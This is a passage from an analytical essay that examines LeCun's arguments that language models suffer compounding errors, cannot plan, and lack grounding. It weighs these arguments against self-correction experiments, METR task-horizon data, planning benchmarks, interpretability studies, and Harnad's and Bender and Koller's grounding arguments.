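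One reason the risk per token can shrink is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of the questions it gets and has a 2% risk of error per token on the other half. Its average risk is 1%, so the simple formula predicts that about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens will be correct. In fact, half of them will be. As answers get longer, a larger share of those still free of errors come from the easier half, so the average risk among them falls. For questions from the harder half, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length.

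Tokens differ as well. In the sentence "The patient should take 50 mg twice a day", a slip in the number matters far more than a slip in the word "should". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the remaining n − k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They argue that e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates, so reliability depends on k, the number of key tokens. If k grows with the logarithm of the answer's length n, the chance of a correct answer falls as a power of n. If k stops growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, the chance stops falling too. For example, with 20 key tokens at a 1% risk of error each and a 0.001% risk on every other token, a 1,000-token answer is correct 81% of the time.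 A 10,000-token answer with the same 20 key tokens is still correct 74% of the time.

The model depends on k growing more slowly than n, and there is little evidence that it does. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. But if that share is constant, k grows in proportion to n. With a 1% risk of error at each key token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have 90 key tokens and be correct at most 40% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would have 900 and almost never be correct. The decay would be slower than in LeCun's version but still exponential. The measurement also identifies tokens that are hard to predict without distant context, which are not necessarily the ones where a mistake ruins the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis and have not fitted it to data.

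### What happens after a mistake

The third premise matters most. Imagine a model that is either on track or off track. While on track, it has a 1% chance per token of going off, and while off track, a 20% chance per token of getting back. In the long run it is on track a fraction

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

of the time. It settles near this level within about 20 tokens and stays there however long the text becomes. LeCun's formula with the same error rate gives 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 for 1,000 tokens.

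Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 95% is the chance that the model is on track at the end, and the 0.00004 is the chance that every token was correct. The stricter standard is appropriate for a list of dosages that a nurse will follow line by line, or for a series of emails that the system sends as it writes them. Being on track at the end is enough for a long calculation of which the user reads only the result. This looser standard mostly applies to reasoning models, which write a long private draft before they answer.

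LeCun's phrase "the set of correct answers" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether the set includes texts in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result. If it does, a corrected mistake does not take the model outside the set, so e counts only the mistakes that the model never corrects, and we cannot estimate it by counting all mistakes.

The result depends heavily on the recovery rate. If the model has a 1% chance per token of getting back on track, instead of 20%, it is on track half the time. At 0.1%, it is on track 9% of the time. With no recovery, the chain reduces to LeCun's formula. So one has to find out how well actual models recover.

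### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted mistakes in seven models' solutions to mathematics problems. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a separate model then altered this text, for example by turning "1.5" into "15" or a multiplication into a division. The first model continued from the altered text as though it had written it, without being told that anything was wrong.

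On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 96.4% of the problems when undisturbed and 89.3% after a planted mistake. The other six models lost 61.6 percentage points on average. LLaMA 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. In one of LLaMA's recoveries, the altered text gave a worker's overtime pay as 1.5 times her regular rate. The model calculated the wage from that figure, then wrote that the factor in the problem was 1.2, and recalculated.

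LeCun's third premise is therefore nearly true for Command R7B but mostly false for R1. Both models write one token at a time and cannot erase what they have written, so token-by-token generation does not by itself prevent recovery. Whether a model can recover seems to depend on its size and training. R1's developers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, which a model is more likely to reach if it detects its mistakes.

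Silver and colleagues point out that planted mistakes may be unusually easy to catch. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested models on their own mistakes. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li asked them to verify and correct the solutions they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its 168 errors, Claude 3 Haiku 29% of 148, and DeepSeek-Chat 17% of 30. Recognizing an error and fixing it turned out to be different abilities. GPT-3.5 classified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%.

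After up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, the correction rate rose to 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude 3 Haiku, but only to 20% for DeepSeek-Chat. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which they repeat when they check their work. Thirty errors are too few to establish this, and the margins of uncertainty for the first-round correction rates overlap. The models are also old, and none had R1's kind of training.

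The two experiments are compatible. A planted "1.5" contradicts a "1.2" that is still visible in the problem, so the model has the evidence it needs to correct the error. When a model has misread the problem, the text as the model interprets it agrees with the mistake. A single recovery rate for all errors is therefore as much of a simplification as a single error rate. Even a reliable reasoning model may recover from nearly all of its arithmetic slips but few of its misunderstandings.

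### Outside checks

Some tasks provide a check that does not depend on the model's own judgment. A program can run code, or verify each line of a formal proof, before the model builds on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that makes up to R attempts at each of N steps and keeps the first one that passes a check. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and an attempt that passes is wrong with probability at most α, the whole chain is correct with probability at least

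[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

In their example, the check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of the accepted ones are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system gets all 100 steps right more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts in total on average. If the rejected attempts were all wrong, the same model without the check would have about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of getting all 100 steps right.

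The exponent N is still there, but it now applies mainly to the error rate of the check, so longer chains need a more precise check. A 95% guarantee over 10,000 steps requires that no more than about one in 195,000 accepted steps be wrong. This assumes the worst case, in which the system never repairs an error it has accepted. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from information theory: a perfect verifier that intervenes occasionally can limit the accumulated error.

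### Errors that lead to more errors

Recovery weakens LeCun's argument, but mistakes could also make further mistakes more likely. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. If it learned to continue a text in the same manner as the text so far, it should make more mistakes when that text is full of them.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than 15 turns before its chance of having made no errors fell below 50%. With a steady accuracy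 of 99%, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall so low, so the model's accuracy must have dropped during the task.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of conversation length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were still nearly perfect when the history was entirely correct. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. In these models, errors make later errors more likely, whereas LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent.

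The Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on, however, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of nothing but wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task more than a plausible continuation, and because the model can no longer see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it works out each turn afresh. Deleting the old history also helped models without a reasoning mode, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

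Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could perform in a single turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, managed no more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 per addition, and possibly lower per token, since each addition may take several tokens. The test does not show whether GPT-5 made so few mistakes or corrected the ones it made. The task is also artificial, and a model could add separate groups of numbers and then combine the subtotals, so the steps need not form one long chain.

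### Success on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on more realistic work. It estimates how long skilled people need for many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its present tasks are that long. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR describes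 its figures as not robust. The latest horizons are therefore lower bounds at best, but even 16 hours is more than 250 times GPT-4's horizon.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) interpreted such curves with a model that closely resembles LeCun's formula. If each minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of failure, the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The horizon for 80% success is then about a third as long, and the horizon for 99% success about one seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. On this reading, LeCun is right that success falls exponentially, but the risk of failure that he expected to doom language models has fallen by a factor of hundreds in three years.

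Ord changed his mind in February 2026, when further analyses led him to conclude that the agents' risk of failure declines as a task goes on, so an agent that survives the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. That would support the opponents of LeCun's argument. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot settle the question, for the same reason that the simple formula failed on a mixture of safe and risky questions.

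Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour, while the other half are hard, and its chance is 30% per hour. The average success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 38% on three-hour tasks. The apparent risk of failure is therefore 40% in the first hour, 25% in the second and 16% in the third. The risk within each task is constant, and it appears to decline only because successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy half.

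Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45%, the same as the success rate of one run on a two-hour task. Two short runs do better than one run of twice the length if the risk rises within each task, and worse if it falls. In METR's data, Zhao found no significant sign of a falling risk for any model. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, the comparison pointed to a rising risk, as one would expect if errors lead to more errors.

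This gives LeCun some support, but only tentatively. In the second release, the effect disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had actually timed people doing. Another possible explanation for the result is that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as difficult for an agent. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths.

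Zhao cites an analysis of the repeated runs by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases an agent either succeeded in all of its attempts at a task or failed in all of them. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Random slips would make an agent succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so consistent failure suggests that the agent lacks something the task requires, whether knowledge, a good method or a model of the situation. This may give critics a more promising objection, but it is separate from the argument from compounding errors and applies to particular tasks, not to long outputs in general.

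### World models compound errors too

LeCun's alternative also has to make predictions in a chain. His planner applies the same world model at every time step, using the predicted state after one action to predict the state after the next. Errors can build up in such a forecast, called a rollout, as they do in generated text.

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε. The measure here is total variation, the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Let Dₜ be this difference for a forecast t steps ahead, given a fixed series of actions. The next prediction adds at most ε of new error. It cannot enlarge the existing difference, since two distributions never move further apart when they pass through the same transition probabilities. Therefore

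Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Dₜ + ε, and after T steps D_T ≤ Tε.

For an error of 1% per step, this bounds the error after 50 steps at 50%. A slightly sharper bound has the same form as LeCun's formula for language models, with states in place of tokens. Suppose the real world and the model's imagined one start from the same state. We can pair their outcomes so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and therefore agree at all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The forecast is then off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, or 39% in this case.

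These are worst cases, and how much error accumulates again depends on whether earlier errors fade. If each step shrinks the existing difference to 79% of its size, as in the two-state chain with recovery, errors of 1% per step never add up to more than 5%. In other systems errors grow. If each collision enlarges an error in a ball's predicted position by 10%, the error is more than a hundred times as large after 50 collisions.

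Errors can also compound in the model that an observer extracts with the competence theorem, because the theorem bounds only the error in single transitions. If every transition has two outcomes, such as a cup falling or not falling, and each extracted probability is off by 0.05, the bound on the error of a forecast 20 steps ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent can still be competent, because it sees the true state after every action and never has to rely on a forecast that long.

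LeCun's planner can benefit from the same kind of feedback. His Harvard slides equate the planner with model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller carries out the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again. Each observation replaces a forecast before its error has grown much. A language model that runs its code and reads the error message gets a similar correction. LeCun can reply that his predictors will make smaller errors per step, since they ignore details that nobody could predict, and that the upper levels of his planner cover long periods in a few steps. Both claims may be right, but they concern the size of ε and T and do not show that errors compound in only one of the two designs.

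### The verdict

LeCun's argument implies that language models will be incompetent over long outputs, but it does not by itself show that they lack a world model. The competence theorem does not refute the argument either, because the theorem assumes competence. If every token carried a 1% risk of irreparable failure, no language model would satisfy that assumption at any useful length.

Only measured success on long tasks can answer the argument, and it has largely refuted the general claim that such success is out of reach. Agents that write one token at a time now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, which would be almost impossible if the per-token risk were close to 1% and errors were permanent. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because reliability falls as tasks get longer, and many users need agents that fail far less than half the time. METR's results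 also do not establish the theorem's premise, which is low regret on goals with varying odds.

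## The argument that language models do not plan

An agent could finish long tasks without foreseeing anything if it had a good habit for every situation it met. According to LeCun, agents built on language models work this way, to the extent that they work at all.

### Two kinds of agent

In his Brown lecture, *World Models*, LeCun said that language-model agents go directly from the current state to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He said that agents from his company, AMI Labs, use a world model to predict what various actions would lead to, and search for those that accomplish the task.

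He argues that language-model agents cannot foresee what their actions will do, because they do not predict the effects of an action before taking it. Brown University quotes him as calling this "a very bad way to produce an action", and possibly a dangerous one. The Decoder reports that, in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, he also argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. The two claims are compatible, since a system that cannot foresee the effects of its actions could cause accidents but could not carry out a plan to do harm.

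The argument's weak point is its premise that these agents predict nothing before they act. The premise correctly describes the design for a single token, because the network goes from the text so far to the next token in one pass. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it sends a command or gives an answer. Similarly, a chess program executes one fixed instruction after another, but the program as a whole searches. Whether an agent plans depends on what the system computes between an observation and an action that affects the world.

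### Sutton's version

In *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested to Sutton that a system could not imitate trillions of words of text without building a world model. Sutton replied that the people who wrote the text have a world model, and the language model only imitates them. In his view, the model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and the next token is what the model should say rather than how the world will respond.

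Patel pointed out that one can ask a language model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that it would answer correctly, but he denied that this was a substantive prediction, because the model would not be surprised, and would not change, if the user did something else.

This argument combines an objection about subject matter with one about learning. The first overlooks Zhu's point that text is full of events and their consequences. In a laboratory notebook, the words after "we heated the mixture to 90 degrees" describe what happened to the mixture. In a saved computer session, the text after a command is the computer's output. A model that predicts such passages well is predicting what happens in the world, although it learns this second-hand, from what people chose to record.

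Sutton is right that an ordinary deployed model does not adjust its parameters after a surprise. But any predictor with fixed parameters fails this test, including a JEPA that has finished training. The test measures whether a system keeps learning, which is separate from whether it can now predict the results of its actions.

Sutton made an exception for mathematics, which he called "more like standard planning", because the consequences follow from stated assumptions and the system has the goal of finding the proof. He said that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. His own design for an agent includes a transition model, which he describes as a belief about what will happen if you do something. He includes abstract knowledge in this model, such as Patel's knowledge of how he had travelled from California to Edmonton for the interview. Much knowledge of that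 kind is available in text.

### Three possible meanings

The conclusion that language-model agents cannot foresee what their actions do could mean any of three things:

- The system holds no information about consequences. A waiter like this does not know that cups slide off tilted trays.
- The system holds the information but does not use it to choose actions. The waiter would answer correctly if someone asked him about tilted trays, but he tilts his own out of habit.
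- The system uses the information, but not by search. The waiter keeps the tray level because of what he knows about cups, without comparing the alternatives each time.

LeCun's phrase "no way to imagine" suggests that the information is missing or at least inaccessible. But his contrast between two designs requires only that language models do not search.

### LeCun's planner and a reasoning model

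LeCun's planner first encodes its observations as a representation of the current state, s₀. It then considers a series of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1} and applies the world model repeatedly to predict the states s₁ to s_T. A task cost C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs G penalize unsafe states along the way. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_T), where each s_{t+1} is the world model's prediction from s_t and a_t.

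LeCun prefers differentiable world models, which let the planner calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost. The planner can then improve all the actions together instead of trying them one by one. LeCun traces this method to work in optimal control from 1962.

For long plans, he proposes several levels, with the upper levels predicting further ahead and in less detail. In his example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, the upper level plans to reach the airport and catch a flight. The level below takes reaching the airport as its goal and plans to go down to the street and find a taxi.

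A reasoning model can carry out similar steps in writing. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on problems from Blocksworld, a standard test of planning. Blocks stand in towers on a table, and a hand can move one block at a time, always from the top of a tower. One problem had 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. The prompt listed every block's position in scrambled order.

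| Step | LeCun's planner | Gemini 3 Pro on the block problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Encodes observations as a state | Works out that seven blocks stand on block 3 and three on block 16 |
| Propose | Takes a candidate series of actions | Writes a plan to clear both blocks and then move block 3 onto block 16 |
| Predict | Computes the state after each action | Writes that block 3 will be on the table and block 16 will be clear |
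| Score | Calculates the task and guardrail costs | Checks the plan against the starting position and looks for unnecessary moves |
| Revise | Changes the actions to lower the cost | Finds nothing to change |

Clearing a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down, and the final move also takes two. The shortest plan therefore has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions.

Before acting, both systems derive a series of actions from a description of the present state and a prediction of later ones. LeCun's description of language-model agents as having "no reasoning" does not fit this case, though it is a much better fit for a model that must answer immediately.

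Gemini still differs from LeCun's planner. LeCun's design requires the planner to predict an action's outcome with its world model and score that outcome before choosing the action. Gemini can skip the prediction, or write a check that doesn't affect its answer. The evidence about Gemini's reasoning is also indirect, because Google's interface shows only a summary. In that summary, Gemini considered a single plan, whereas LeCun's planner compares many and gives each a numerical score.

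Some newer systems combine the two designs. The survey *World Models* describes LCDrive, which alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results with a learned world model. FutureX uses its world model only when a scene is complicated enough to need it.

### Planning benchmarks

Early results supported the critics. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested models on PlanBench, a benchmark that two of them had helped develop in 2022. The 600 Blocksworld problems they used had three to five blocks and took 2 to 16 steps to solve. The best model without reasoning training, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. When the researchers renamed the actions and conditions in the same problems, no model without reasoning training reached 5%. According to Bohnet and colleagues, Kambhampati had blamed failures like these on the lack of an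 internal world model.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A planner that had traced the consequences of its steps should have noticed that such a plan did not reach the goal.

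One remedy was to check plans outside the model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) combined o1 models with a program that verifies plans, which guarantees that any plan the system outputs is correct. The combination also solved more problems than the models alone.

Later models have overtaken most of these results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners, which are programs built specifically for planning problems. The test used 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use software tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem. A separate program checked every plan. To see how much the models relied on familiar words,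 the researchers also replaced all names with random strings.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

In its reasoning, Gemini often identified Blocksworld and three other domains despite the random names, so similar problems in its training data may have helped. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with the random names. The classical planners still need far less compute, typically solving a problem within seconds on one processor core.

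Results still vary a lot between recent models. On four sets of PlanBench problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports average success rates of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash without help and 76.6% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a pipeline built around a formal planning language. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent using OpenAI's o3 handled basic Blocksworld tasks but did worse when the tasks added constraints on block size or hid part of the state.

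The prompts in these benchmarks state when each action is possible and what it changes, which amounts to giving the model the transition function. The benchmarks therefore test whether a model can use these rules to choose actions, not whether it has learned how the world works. The best models can now do this kind of planning, which Sutton was already willing to grant in mathematics.

### A method or a search?

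A correct Blocksworld plan of several hundred steps can't come from memorized answers, because even ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements, which gives some 3.5 quadrillion combinations of start and goal. But such a plan doesn't require search, because there is a simple general method, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This method requires keeping track of where the blocks are, but not comparing alternative plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often uses this method, which LeCun's division into direct reactions and search leaves out.

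Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. If the model had tried and rejected alternatives, it would probably have needed more tokens per step on problems with more alternatives. The researchers conclude that it simulates the problem step by step, keeping track of which blocks are free, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that it repeats a fixed pattern.

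To make the usual method less suitable, they placed two of the blocks needed for the goal in the same tower. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share of problems for which it found a shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. A thorough search would have found the shorter ones. The 21% also implies that more than half of Gemini's successful plans on the easier version were not optimal, although the paper claims that almost all of them were.

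The results of Corrêa and colleagues show a similar pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain with repetitive actions, where the best classical planner solved 38. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a careless early move can ruin the game many moves later. Gemini solved 15 of these problems, and the best classical planner solved 22. Sokoban may be harder for other reasons, but the gap is what one would expect if Gemini is better at applying methods than at searching.

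### Planning without writing it down

Some planning takes place in a network's activations before any of it appears in the text. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the model had considered rhymes by the break between the two lines, though the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line.

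A representation can be active without the model using it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines two tests. The weaker test is whether an observer can read the coming rhyme from the activations at one position much better than from those at others. In the stronger test, researchers replace those activations with ones from a run heading for a different rhyme. If the output switches to the new rhyme, the network was using the information stored at that position.

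*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of the stronger kind from many models. The researchers altered the activations at the end of the first line to steer the models toward a different rhyme. This changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. The earlier words would not have changed if the models picked a rhyme only at the last word. The same technique worked for answers to questions.

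Language models can thus use information about later words when choosing earlier ones. But those later words are part of their own output, which they control. Predicting that a line will end in "rabbit" is different from predicting what a database will do when an agent deletes a table. The experiments also do not show whether the model compared "rabbit" with "habit" by working out the line each would produce.

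### Using a language model as a simulator

A developer can also add the missing search outside the language model. In RAP ("reasoning via planning"), the same language model proposes actions and predicts the state each action would lead to. A conventional search program uses these predictions to explore a tree of possible futures and pick a promising branch. This is close to LeCun's planner, except that the world model is a language model with a prompt.

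*PlanU* (2025) compared planning methods on Blocksworld using three small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. RAP did better than tree of thoughts, in which the model writes and evaluates several partial solutions, and tree of thoughts did better than a single written chain of reasoning. The models therefore had information that they did not fully use when they reasoned in a single chain. The comparison does not show how much of RAP's advantage came from predicting states and how much from its search procedure. Predicting states is also easy in Blocksworld, because the rules are few and nothing happens by chance.

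Acting on predictions helps only if they are accurate enough. Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions, only one of which works, and its habits lead it to the right one 60% of the time. It now predicts the outcome of each action, and each prediction is correct with probability q, independently of everything else. If the predictions favor one action, the agent takes it, and otherwise it follows its habit. It chooses correctly with probability

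q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.6.

For q = 90%, this is about 92%. For q = 50%, it is 55%, which is worse than habit alone. The agent does as well as habit at about 55% accuracy. Prediction errors also grow over a rollout of several steps, which makes the forecasts less useful. An agent with poor forecasts may therefore be right to ignore them.

### Why next-token training does not make a myopic agent

Whether an agent is myopic depends on the goals it can achieve, not on how it was trained, and training on single tokens can produce competence at long series of goals. Language models may seem myopic, and so to need no world model, because pretraining scores them on one token at a time. Patel himself compared next-token training to reinforcement learning with a very short horizon.

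One reason is that the best next token often depends on something far away. Suppose a training text describes a map on which eight paths lead out from a central point, names a destination at the end of one path, and then lists the stops on the way there. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A model that ignores the destination can do no better than give each path a probability of 1/8, so its penalty on the first stop is ln 8, or about 2.1. To do better on that token, the model has to look ahead, for example by tracing the path back from the destination, which brings the penalty close to zero.

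By the chain rule, a model that got every next-token probability right would reproduce the full distribution of human writing, including texts whose authors planned many steps ahead.

Training also shapes what the network computes in advance. When the network predicts a word, it can use its activations at earlier positions. An error on the last word of a line can therefore change what the network learns to compute at the line break before it, where the rhyme experiments found the plan. In reinforcement training, the score often depends on the outcome of a whole answer or task, so the objective covers many steps.

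None of this guarantees that a model will learn to look ahead. In the map example, the previous stop determines each stop after the first. On a route with 20 stops, a model can get 19 right without considering the destination, so looking ahead improves its predictions very little. Bachmann and Nagarajan proposed this kind of task in 2024 because next-token predictors struggle with it. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solves large problems with the same structure after writing out its reasoning.

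Pretraining is shortsighted in that it doesn't reward the model for steering events, since the training text is fixed and the model's guess has no effect on what comes next. Sutton makes this point when he denies that predicting the next token is a goal: "if you predict them, you don't influence them." He is right about pretraining, but the theorem's conditions concern what the agent can achieve once it is trained.

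### The verdict

An agent that meets the conditions of the competence theorem in some environment must have information about what its actions do there. Blocksworld satisfies the theorem's conditions on the environment, since an agent can reach any arrangement of the blocks from any other, but Sokoban does not, because boxes can get stuck in corners. Nobody in these studies measured regret on the either-or goals that the theorem requires, so the refutation remains conditional. Even a successful refutation in Blocksworld would prove little, because the model has just read the rules.

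Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses this information, by search or otherwise. Their method could not show this, because it uses only the action the agent takes for each history and goal. A planner that searches and a table that lists the planner's choice in every case have the same policy, so an observer would extract the same world model from both, even though choosing an action from the table involves no prediction.

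Whether language models use what they know is therefore an experimental question, and the experiments count against a general claim that they don't. Altering a planned rhyme changes the words that lead up to it, and the best models can work through hundreds of correct steps from a list of rules. LeCun's claim that language models do not search the way his planner does is better supported. The evidence suggests that they often follow a method that works, so they may fail in situations where they know of none. His planner also has to check each predicted state against its guardrails before it acts, while a language model can act without checking anything.

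## The argument that text gives no grounding

A language model can predict the effects of an action only if it has learned something about the world, no matter how it chooses its words. Critics doubt that a system trained on text can learn about the world because, in their view, its words are not grounded, meaning they are not connected to the things they stand for.

Critics use the word "grounding" for two different arguments. The semantic argument is that symbols have no meaning for a system that has learned them only from other symbols, however skillfully it uses them. The learning argument is that text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn how things behave. Correct predictions about what happens when a cup spills could refute the learning argument, but not the semantic one.

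### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads to more characters to look up, never to the things they refer to. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from little more than this, but Harnad points out that they already knew a first language and had experience of the world. Someone who had to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary would have neither.

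His argument concerns symbol systems, which combine tokens by explicit rules that take account only of the tokens' shapes. It has four steps:

1. The shapes are arbitrary. Nothing about the word "cup" resembles a cup.
2. The rules would work in the same way if "cup" stood for something else, or for nothing.
3. Defining a symbol by means of other symbols does not help, because the same is true of them.
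4. Any meaning in the system therefore comes from the people who interpret it, as it does with the words in a book.

Harnad proposes building meaning from the senses. A system would first form sensory images of things, then learn which features distinguish, say, horses from everything else, and attach a name to the result. Once it had enough of these names, it could learn others from descriptions. A child who knows boards and rims by sight can learn what a tray is from a sentence. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls these two routes direct and indirect grounding. Most words need only indirect grounding, but a model trained on text alone has no directly grounded words to start from.

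Harnad's 1990 argument does not cover neural networks, which he did not count as symbol systems. He suggested using them to learn categories from sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the problem still arises for language models. A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts according to the contexts in which the token appears. The vectors are less arbitrary than words, since "cup" and "mug" get similar ones. But the similarity comes from how people use the words, and the model has never encountered either object.

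### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, directed the semantic argument at language models. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. M contains pairs (e, i), such as the words "Open the window!" and the wish that somebody open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. They argue as follows:

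- A language model trains only on form, which is the words without the situations in which people use them.
- Meaning relates form to something outside language.
- Form alone does not contain enough information to reconstruct that relation.
- A model trained only on form therefore cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it reads.

Bender and Koller use a story to support the claim that form does not contain enough information. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one castaway. It handles small talk well. Then the other castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for improvements. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can only offer stock praise. When a bear attacks her and she asks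 how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful advice.

Bender and Koller use the story to predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They sent the plea about the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models have done much better. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that they often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller also thought that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies to keep up the deception, but Gemini's block-stacking plans show that a language model can answer far more questions than it could have memorized.

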